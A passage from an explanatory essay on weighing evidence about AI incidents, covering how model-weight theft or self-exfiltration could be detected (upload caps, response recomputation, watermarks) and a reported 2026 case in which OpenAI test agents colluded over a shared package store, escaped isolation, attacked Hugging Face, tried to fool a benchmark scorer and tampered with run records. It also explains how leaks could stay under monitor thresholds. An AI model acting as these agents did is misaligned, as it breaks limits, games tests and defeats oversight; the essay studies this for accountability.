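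Even if the chips are certainly in the building, their replies would be the same whether they were running the stolen model or the bank's software, so the likelihood ratio for the newspaper's claim is close to 1. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

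If a few chips don't reply to the challenge, that means little at first, because they may have failed or a firewall could be blocking the challenge. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, operators would replace about 18 a year in this building. If 400 chips stopped replying on the night of the alleged theft, the owner would have much more to explain, but the missing replies would still not show what those chips were doing.

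A delay check could refute a more specific claim. If the newspaper had listed the serial numbers of the chips running the model, and those chips replied to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, they would be within 100 km of that city. Johor is much farther away, so those chips could not be in the named building at that moment. Other chips in the building might still be running the model.

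Those other chips may not be on any register. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A register of US exports would also miss chips that other countries make for themselves. Under Huizenga's text, the requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, and a claim about an American developer may well involve chips there. To test the claim about Johor, investigators would need to search the building for undeclared machines and get trustworthy attestations of what each machine had loaded at the time. Even if they found nothing, whoever had the weights could be running them on rented chips somewhere else.

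## Records that could show whether model weights left

An investigator would do better to start with the developer's own systems, where the copying would usually have begun, because a search for a running copy elsewhere could go on indefinitely.

### Where copying leaves a trace

Suppose a thief wants the encrypted file that holds a model's weights. The thief has to read the file from storage, obtain the key that decrypts it, move the data across the developer's network, send it out and save it on another machine. Each step can leave a record:

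| Place | What the record can show | Who keeps it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Which account read which file, and when | The developer or its cloud provider | As long as the developer chooses, but Amazon's cloud logs reads of individual files only if the customer turns this on |
| Decryption keys | Which account asked to decrypt, and when | Whoever runs the key service, often the cloud provider | 90 days in Amazon's default event history |
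| Internal transfers | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | The developer or its cloud provider | Often weeks; Google's cloud keeps most logs for 30 days by default |
| Outbound traffic | Destination, time and volume | The developer, its cloud provider and internet carriers | Weeks or months for summaries, days for full contents |
| Receiving host | The file itself and the time it arrived | Whoever runs the host, possibly the thief | Until somebody deletes it or the rental ends |

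These periods are cloud defaults and common practice. A developer can pay to keep its logs for years, but if an accusation surfaces six months after the event, some other records may already have been deleted, and a witnessed log would not restore them.

The storage and key logs can also miss a theft from the servers that answer users' requests. Those servers hold decrypted weights in memory all day, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't need to open the file or ask for the key. Both logs would look normal, and the main evidence would be outbound traffic. However, outbound traffic alone does not suggest that weights were stolen. A model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI firm Hugging Face in July 2026, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), and an intrusion like that sends data out even if no weights move. Weights differ from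 other outbound data in their size.

### How long a terabyte takes

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outbound traffic at 10 GB a day, the same transfer takes 100 days. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed slowing transfers this way because caps are simple to enforce and keep working even if an intruder controls every server behind them.

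Caps also make a developer's denial easier to check. If an intruder controlled a group of servers for 30 days behind a cap of 10 GB per day, at most 300 GB could have left over the network, so a complete 1 TB copy of the weights could not have left that way. An auditor can test this by checking the size of the weights file, the cap's settings on each of the 30 days, and whether any connection bypasses the device that enforces the cap. The internet carrier's traffic totals would be especially useful, because the developer cannot edit them.

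A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers, though. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. A cap just above that traffic would delay a thief by about one day. A limit of 10 GB a day would suit an isolated research cluster but not a popular public service. They propose compressing responses before they cross the capped connection and restoring them on the other side. Compression with a language model shrank chat text to about a tenth of its size, which would allow a cap ten times lower and extend the delay from about one day to ten. A commenter thought 1 to 10 TB was more realistic for both a data centre's daily output and a model's weights, which leaves the ratio between them very uncertain.

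A thief could also compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that weights could shrink 16 to 100 times if the thief is willing to retrain the model afterwards. Shrinking two-byte weights 16 times leaves about one bit per weight, so our trillion weights would take up 125 GB and pass through the 10 GB daily cap in 12.5 days. The auditor could then no longer rule out that the weights were copied during a 30-day intrusion. Brown and colleagues tested the lower figure on a small model, which still worked nearly as well. They based the figures near 100 on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not run the full tests on a recovered model.

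A faster transfer also gives the developer less time to notice it. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1 percent, as Brown and colleagues assume, the developer would have a 9.5 percent chance of catching a 100-day transfer and a 1.2 percent chance of catching a 12.5-day transfer.

The cap must also apply to the total across all servers. If each of 100 servers may send 10 GB a day, an intruder who controls all of them can move 1 TB in a day without exceeding any server's limit.

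### Checking responses against a recomputation

A developer that serves customers has to let responses out, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in them by choosing among plausible next words according to a code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) show how to limit this.

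A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The server then adds random noise *g*ᵢ, which it generates from a starting number, the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the *i* that maximises ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

Here *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the noise affects the choice of token. Another server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same token. A trusted server can therefore recompute every choice in a logged response. This takes several times less compute than generating the response did, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

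Chips and software round numbers in slightly different ways, so even honest servers sometimes disagree. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched, and that only two or three alternatives were usually possible where they did not. This leaves a dishonest server little room. If the checker would accept *n*ₜ different tokens at position *t*, the response can carry at most

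log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + log₂ *n*₃ + …

hidden bits without raising a flag. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. A 500-token answer in which 2 percent of positions allow two tokens can hide 10 bits.

For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues put the limit on data smuggled out in responses below 0.5 percent of what the responses could otherwise carry. At that rate, a 1 TB model that could have left in a day's traffic would take more than 200 days, or about 25 days if the thief had shrunk it to 125 GB.

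The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent. On a million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false flags and the second about 100.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up, tested the simplest policy a developer could use to act on the flags, which is to raise an alarm at the first token in the most serious category. Over runs of 250 responses, this alarm went off in 98 to 100 percent of honest runs. It missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed, because that server used only high-ranking tokens, which the rule treats as merely suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine flags, so the result counts against this alarm and not against their limit on leakage.

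Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over many responses. Each response multiplies a running score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the response contains a mismatch too large to blame easily on rounding and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets before it sees the response. The monitor keeps seven such scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. If honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

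This detector caught every simulated attack by a server without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Slow leaks by a server with the seed were harder to detect. On one of the four models, the detector caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.03 hidden bits per token. If a service sent out 1 TB of text a day at two bytes per token, and every response leaked at that rate, about 1.9 GB would leak each day. The 125 GB copy would take a little over two months, and running the detector for longer might well catch it. However, a 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, so an investigator who finds no large transfer should also check whether anyone copied the encrypted file earlier.

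TOPLOC, a related method, checks which model, prompt and numerical precision a server used (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The server saves 258 bytes for every 32 tokens as a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a checker with the same weights can then verify. Ong and colleagues reported no false positives or negatives in their tests, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the method to check work by untrusted computers in a real training run. Karvonen and colleagues found it less reliable for small changes in precision. They also point out that a server could write any text and compute a valid fingerprint afterwards, which makes the method unsuitable for finding hidden data.

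This assumes an honest checker and a tamper-evident log of every prompt, response and seed. If the developer checks only a sample of responses, the intruder must not be able to predict which ones will be checked. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude timing signals, uploads from a developer's laptop and theft of the machine.

### Recognising a copy

If a suspected copy of the weights turns up elsewhere, investigators can examine it without first establishing how it left. Its hash will match the developer's only if nobody has altered or compressed the file, so they would usually have to compare the weights directly. Between two unrelated sets of *N* weights, the correlation that arises by chance is typically around 1/√*N*, or 0.001 for a million weights. A correlation of 0.9 would not be due to chance, and light fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) would not hide it. There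 could still be an innocent explanation, since two developers may have started from the same openly released model.

A thief can also rearrange the weights so that the model works as before but the numbers no longer line up. Brown and colleagues examined this as a defence, in which the developer keeps rearranging its own weights so that stolen fragments do not fit together, and showed how to undo much of it. Part of a language model uses two grids of weights, *W*_Q and *W*_K, only through their product. For any invertible matrix *O*,

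(*O*⁻ᵀ *W*_Q)ᵀ (*O* *W*_K) = *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K

so the product stays the same while both grids change. An investigator could compare the products instead of the weights.

Brown and colleagues found a watermark more promising. They hid 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record when and on which server the developer had placed that copy. If the same layer of an unrelated model yielded random bits, the chance of a full match would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The watermark remained fully readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test deliberate removal. Their method for restoring a heavily compressed model used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, so it is unclear whether the watermark would survive the kind of theft they describe. A developer should also publish a commitment to the watermark and its position in advance, because otherwise a sceptic could suspect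 the developer of choosing them after seeing the file.

Investigators can often only send prompts to a suspected copy because it runs behind someone else's service. They can turn off the randomness, ask chosen questions and compare the answers with the original's. This comparison can miss a real copy. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies offering the same model, Kimi K2, in which some scored only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the reference version in how the model used tools. The comparison can also produce false matches. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95 percent of tokens matched after they slightly altered a model's settings, so a high score cannot distinguish an exact copy from a closely related model. Asking a model to identify itself is even less reliable, since DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024.

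A model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, may share the original's style, mistakes and answers to unusual questions even if no weights ever left. Similar behaviour is therefore a good reason to demand the weights file, but weak proof of theft without it.

A leak from Mistral, a French developer, shows how these clues combine. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face's public site. People who tried it became suspicious because its answers resembled those of a Mistral model whose weights the company had not released. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the question by confirming that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. Mensch also said that Mistral had trained the model starting from Meta's Llama 2, so a strong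 correlation with Llama 2's weights would have been real but would have suggested the wrong owner.

### One copy against every exit

The Mistral weights leaked through a customer. Even perfect records of Mistral's own network could have shown no theft, and Mistral could truthfully have said that nothing had left its servers while the model was on a public website.

A single authenticated copy of the weights found outside the developer's systems is enough to confirm an escape, provided the developer had not released that version itself. The copy does not show who took the weights or whether a system copied itself, though a watermark might narrow down when and where they left. To refute a claimed escape, the developer needs records covering every route out, including backups, laptops, removable drives, cloud providers and customers.

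The likelihood ratio from earlier shows what partial coverage is worth. Let *c* be the chance that a thief would have used a monitored exit, and *d* the chance that the monitoring would have caught it. The probability of clean records despite a theft is

1 − *c* · *d*

With *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.95 this is 0.145, so clean records cut the odds of a theft about sevenfold. An initial 10 percent chance of theft would fall to about 1.6 percent. If only half the routes are monitored (*c* = 0.5), the odds roughly halve. Better detectors cannot make up for the unmonitored routes, since even *d* = 1 would only halve the odds.

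### What developers publish about their exits

No developer appears to publish enough for outsiders to estimate *c* and *d*. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. It did not give the size of the limit, so outsiders cannot repeat the 100-day calculation for its models. The controls are among more than 100 security measures, another of which requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

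Anthropic's February 2026 risk report considers the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 might copy its own weights to an outside server. It rates security measures specific to model weights as only a "weak" mitigating factor and relies more on monitoring, on the grounds that a model attempting this would very likely reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

Developers rent data centres from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so model weights could leave by routes the developers don't directly control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic has promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including those at these three companies. Outsiders cannot determine whether Anthropic has kept that promise without knowing what the cloud providers' staff can access and which records the providers keep.

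For now, the public has to judge denials largely by their plausibility. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody had taken any weights. This is believable because such a key lets its holder send prompts to a model but not open the file that holds its weights. If the intruders had instead reached a server that held the weights, Anthropic would need to support the same denial with the cap, the dates and the traffic totals.

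## Records that could show whether a system acted on its own

Another common claim about AI incidents is that a system "acted on its own", meaning here that no person instructed, approved or knowingly set up the act. The claim can still be true if somebody launched the system for another purpose or guarded it badly, although that person may be to blame. To test the claim, an investigator has to check every place where an instruction could have entered.

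| Record | Human involvement it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompts | An order to do the act, or one loose enough to invite it |
| System settings | Tools, network access and time limits that somebody chose |
| Disabled safeguards | Filters or approval steps that somebody switched off |
| Commands and results | A step that a person typed, or a script somebody prepared |
| Reasoning text | Mention of an instruction that appears nowhere else |
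| Messages between agents | An order passed on by another agent, or by a person posing as one |
| Human log-ins | Somebody at the controls when the act began |

The developer or operator usually holds nearly all of these records. The victim of an attack sees mainly the commands that reach its own machines, and those look the same whether a person ordered the attack or the system acted on its own.

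### The Moltbook posts

Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". People were judging from the posts alone whether the agents had acted on their own.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 each. The site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending a simple request. Until 1 February, a badly configured database also let outsiders take over any agent's account and edit existing posts. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a human impostor had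 written a given post.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human involvement in the timing. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, whereas an owner can prompt one at any moment. For each account, Li computed the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Four gaps of 4 hours each give a value of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were classed as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

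None of the six themes that made headlines started with a clearly autonomous account. Accounts with irregular timing started the talk of consciousness, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto was in the unclear range. Such posts became about seven times rarer after a shutdown forced owners to log their agents back in, which Li takes as evidence of human involvement. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

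The screenshots are the strongest evidence, because timing reveals little about any single post. An owner can write a manifesto and schedule it, and an unreliable server can make an agent's timing look irregular when no one has intervened. Li also explains the shutdown in two conflicting ways, saying in one passage that human-operated accounts returned first and in another that scheduled agents resumed before their owners got involved. The owners' prompts would have settled the matter, but the site could not check them.

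### How two companies found the same intrusion

An incident in July 2026 left much better records. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company said it did not know which model was involved. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that it was apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

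At that point Hugging Face had good evidence that the attack was automated but very little about who had ordered it. It had recorded more than 17,000 events across many short-lived machines. A criminal who started an attack program and left it running could have produced the same records, and people had chosen the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign. The likelihood ratio for the claim that no person had ordered the attack was therefore close to 1.

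According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) includes a timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, that lists this under 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to a test of its models' hacking skills but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

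The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. While dealing with its own intruder, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day.

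The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some of theirs on the open internet, where another intruder could have found them. The server name and the storage account make a coincidence unlikely. Each company had gathered its evidence before it knew what the other had.

### What the agents had been doing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI released its report. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining records, on terms that a later section covers.

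The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them starting on 7 July, each meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

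The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they shared JFrog's Artifactory, a store of software packages. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help there, and other agents answered. About 1,200 agents eventually used Artifactory as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat the benchmark.

The agents also got onto the internet through flaws in Artifactory, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. By the afternoon of 11 July, most agents active on the board had joined an attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in all. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected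 with hacking benchmarks (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Many agents stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### How much the records captured

Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, then matched them with its own platform logs. The agents had full control of that machine and could have altered its logs, so the reconstruction is most reliable where Hugging Face's own logs contain the same action. The total counts only the actions that Hugging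 Face recovered.

METR and Redwood had two sets of records from OpenAI. One was a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files that they could identify, plus a few thousand less certain items. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text.

METR used the overlap between the two sets to estimate what was missing. OpenAI had first given it about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the author of only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, and its own larger test suggested that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym run from those dates that mentioned the board's address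 and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

With the larger set, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them. For six more they found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped part of it. They found no author for the remaining one. METR concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of it.

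With a sample of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 86 to 97 percent for messages with a known action and about 94.6 to almost 100 percent for messages with a known author. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite support "well over 95 percent".

These figures measure coverage of the board only. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged some files through other services. Both the sample and the search that selected the transcripts would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

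Most actions also had no recorded time. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, and estimated the rest. If an agent saw time *t*₁ and then, *n* steps later, time *t*₂, the estimate for step *k* is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*k* / *n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

A step's missing time can be estimated from the known times on either side of it. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 40 steps later, 14:20, the tenth of those steps is estimated at 14:05. METR tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test drew more heavily on stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

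Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all this material in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The other, an unreleased research model, accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

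### Where the accounts confirm each other

| Finding | Supporting records | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs and replaced credentials; OpenAI's server name and the agents' stored files | Strong: two companies gathered them separately |
| Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July | OpenAI's list of events (16:07); METR's estimated times (around 16:00) | Partial: METR made its own estimates, but from OpenAI's data |
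| The agents lost access on 13 July | Hugging Face's timeline; transcripts in which agents find that their credentials no longer work | Strong |
| Artifactory had previously unknown flaws | OpenAI's reports to JFrog; JFrog's release notes | Good: JFrog had to fix its own product |
| Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Prompts, transcripts and board messages | Weak: all of them came from OpenAI |

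Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. The list supports OpenAI's account of how the agents got out, but it doesn't show whether a person was directing them.

The accounts do not match everywhere. The earliest action Hugging Face recovered came about six hours before the time OpenAI gives for when the agents first ran code on the outside machine. Hugging Face also counted submissions to that machine, which may explain the difference. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the main board's first message to about 23:00. METR found that that message's author had learned about seven hours earlier that it could write there, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message. Separate reconstructions can be expected to differ in small ways like these,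 and neither difference affects who did what.

### Whether a person gave the order

The prompts are the best evidence that nobody told the agents to carry out the attack. METR found that all or nearly all of the agents involved had started with ExploitGym tasks, in which they were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents' reasoning text also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They appear not to have expected the benchmark's scorer to read that text, which makes it more credible evidence of their intent. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain commands that agents had falsified, but the only falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests.

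On Moltbook, a person could pose as an agent. This probably did not happen often on the Artifactory board, since only one of the 100 messages traced had no known author among the agents. The upper end of the confidence interval for that share is about 5.4 percent, or some 3,400 of the 63,000 messages, so a human could still have written a few decisive messages.

Tracing each decisive step is more informative. METR traced the search for Hugging Face credentials to the agent that had started the board. That agent had come across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, and its reasoning text shows it considering whether to ask the other agents for a login. It then posted about the dataset, and another agent found the credentials the next day. No human instruction appears in that sequence.

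Neither of METR's main datasets was a record of staff log-ins, which would help to show whether anyone at OpenAI had intervened. On that question, the public depends largely on OpenAI's statement that the agents' actions were unintended. OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that its agents carried out the attack, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to hacking a partner. But it is weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because a company that had ordered it would have a strong reason to blame the agents.

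It is less clear whether anyone approved the agents' behaviour. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an earlier ExploitGym run. Responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaw they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the message board mattered. Some staff had tolerated similar behaviour, but there is no sign that anyone approved an attack on Hugging Face.

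People also made the attack more likely by how they set up the tests. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting round restrictions, which reinforced the habit.

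The agents' reasoning text recorded their plans in detail, but nobody read it in time. OpenAI was not using its automated monitoring of that text to catch this behaviour either. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This evidence gives good support to the claim that the system acted without instruction. Probably nobody knowingly set up the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff knowingly created conditions that made some kind of break-out more likely.

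### The public dispute

Some people dismissed the incident as publicity. Platformer's July column *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Bluesky user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The column replies that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners without the company noticing for several days, and that law enforcement had become involved. The columnist discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic.

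Hugging Face's records make it very hard to believe that the attack was invented, but an attack staged by OpenAI would have left the same traces on Hugging Face's servers. The transcripts, on which METR published its findings a month later, are better evidence against staging, because they show behavior that would be odd to stage as an advertisement for the models. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden strings they needed, but they then spent days trying to fool a check that they expected the benchmark to make, although OpenAI was not running it.

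Platformer also considers a milder accusation, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage. The records cannot settle this accusation because it concerns how OpenAI described the incident, not what happened.

Before METR's report appeared, the computer scientist Cal Newport accepted the facts but objected to the word "rogue". Newport argued that systems built for ExploitGym are meant to get around restrictions and break into servers. OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails and let the system run with no human checking its plans, so Newport considered OpenAI's "sloppiness" the real story. Newport also cited *Financial Times* reporting that people had warned OpenAI about the risk of a "breakaway hacking incident".

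The August reports largely support Newport's claim of carelessness. They also show that the incident was stranger than Newport's description, in which a model proposed a plan and the surrounding software carried it out. METR found hundreds of agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, dividing up work and assigning one another tasks over several days. The attack on another company was not part of an agent's task in ExploitGym, which is to break into an assigned program.

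Another of Platformer's critics argued, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." The prompt in this case is available, at least to METR, and it directed the agent away from Hugging Face. The claim that no person ordered the attack does not depend on whether an AI agent can have intentions.

Platformer holds that AI companies are responsible for their models' actions and do not fully control those models. The evidence is consistent with both claims. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 1998 logging protocol described earlier, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A reader replied that intent would be harder to prove here and that the incident looked more like recklessness. A court would want many of the same records as METR, plus evidence of what OpenAI's staff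 knew after 27 June.

### What a witnessed log would have added

Suppose OpenAI had kept the kind of witnessed log described earlier, with hourly top hashes, for both its transcripts and the message board.

Hourly top hashes would have settled most doubts about later edits. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the computers that ran Artifactory, so they could have changed or deleted old messages. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. With the hashes, METR could have checked the copy against the board's contents on 13 July. It could also have confirmed that nobody at OpenAI had edited the transcripts in the weeks before handing them over, instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance that they were unredacted.

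Selective disclosure would also have been easier to spot. Because the log would number every run, the investigators would have known that 285 transcripts were a small fraction of the total. They could also have demanded a random sample of the runs that OpenAI's searches had not selected. If *n* randomly chosen runs show no sign of the attack, one can be 95 percent confident that the share of unselected runs that took part is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 would put that limit at 1 percent, so if 30,000 runs were unexamined, as many as 300 of them could still have taken part. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that number to 30.

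The log would have helped somewhat with timing, since staged commitments would have shown the approximate hour of an action. But METR estimated that resets wiped 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, and a log of the resulting transcripts would have had the same gaps. It also would not have contained a remark one employee made to another, or anything agents exchanged through a service OpenAI did not record.

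Proof that nobody had altered the agents' reasoning text would also not have settled what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI and METR studied the same agents' reasoning text and interpreted it differently.

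## Claims that an AI erased its own traces

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. This makes it easier to believe a claim that an AI did something serious and then deleted the evidence. It seems impossible to refute such a claim with records, because anyone making it can say the AI deleted whatever entries are missing.

*Conspiracy theories and their epistemology*, from Cardiff University, distinguishes two roles that a hidden plot can have in a theory. The plot has a causal role when it explains what happened, and a "meta-evidential" role when it explains why the evidence points the other way. In a claim that an AI erased its own traces, the AI has both roles, because it is said to have caused the incident and removed the evidence. The claim can therefore explain away the absence of any record.

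### What an empty log is worth

Suppose somebody claims that an AI copied its weights out during run 88 and then removed every sign of the transfer from the developer's log. The log shows no transfer. That is what we would expect if the AI erased everything, and also what we would expect if nothing happened, so the likelihood ratio is

P(empty log | AI erased everything) / P(empty log | nothing happened) = 1 / 1 = 1

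A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of such an incident should still think so.

Now suppose there are independent records that the AI could not reach, such as an internet carrier's traffic totals, and that they would catch 95 percent of such incidents. They would look clean after 5 percent of incidents and, if they never raise false alarms, whenever nothing happened. If they are clean, the reader's 20 percent becomes

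(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.01 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2 percent

Most real records fall somewhere between these cases. Let *e* be the chance that an AI that caused the incident also managed to clean the records. The chance of finding clean records after an incident is then *e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.05, which gives:

| Chance that the AI cleaned the records | Chance of an incident after a clean search |
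|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 11.6 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent |

The dispute is therefore mostly about *e*, which depends on who held the records and what access the AI had.

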